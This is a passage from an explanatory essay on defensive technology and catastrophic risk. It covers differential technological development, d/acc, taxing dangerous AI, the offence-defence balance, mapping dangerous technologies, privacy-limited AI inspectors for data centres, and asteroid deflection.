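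Defensive technology avoids this problem where it works. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as systems for spotting disease outbreaks. The programmer Vitalik Buterin makes a related proposal called "d/acc". Nielsen points out that neither proposal includes a way to make protective technology profitable. A company that makes everyone safer cannot charge everyone who benefits, so markets provide too little protection. Nielsen suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, like a tax on carbon.

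Defence may also be harder than attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a cure takes much longer to develop than a disease takes to spread, and that water and power systems can run for years on software with known flaws. They favour sharing a technology widely if it mainly helps defenders, and restricting it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Some defences also create risks between states. An effective missile shield would protect a city from a leader who did not fear retaliation, but it could also let its owner attack without fearing retaliation. This is one reason the superpowers agreed to limit such shields in 1972.

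Ćirković would map possible technologies and work out which ones are dangerous before anyone develops them. Governments could then avoid particular lines of research without watching the whole population. But a public map would show attackers where to look, and Nielsen warns that naming a dangerous possibility can be almost enough to bring it about. A secret map would avoid that danger but give its holders an advantage over everyone else.

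Where monitoring is unavoidable, it might be possible to limit what it reveals. Nielsen raises the idea of "provably beneficial surveillance", and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre and report only whether it follows the rules. A rival government would learn whether a company was training a forbidden model, but nothing about its products or customers. Everyone would still have to trust the people who built the inspector and could change its instructions.

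Protective systems are usually the safest things to spread widely, but they too need to be checked for possible misuse. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that the United States encourage its allies to test their own asteroid deflection systems, because a saboteur could wreck a single effort. In the wrong hands, though, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. Kallenborn and Ackerman also recommend building more seed banks, which can't be used as weapons.
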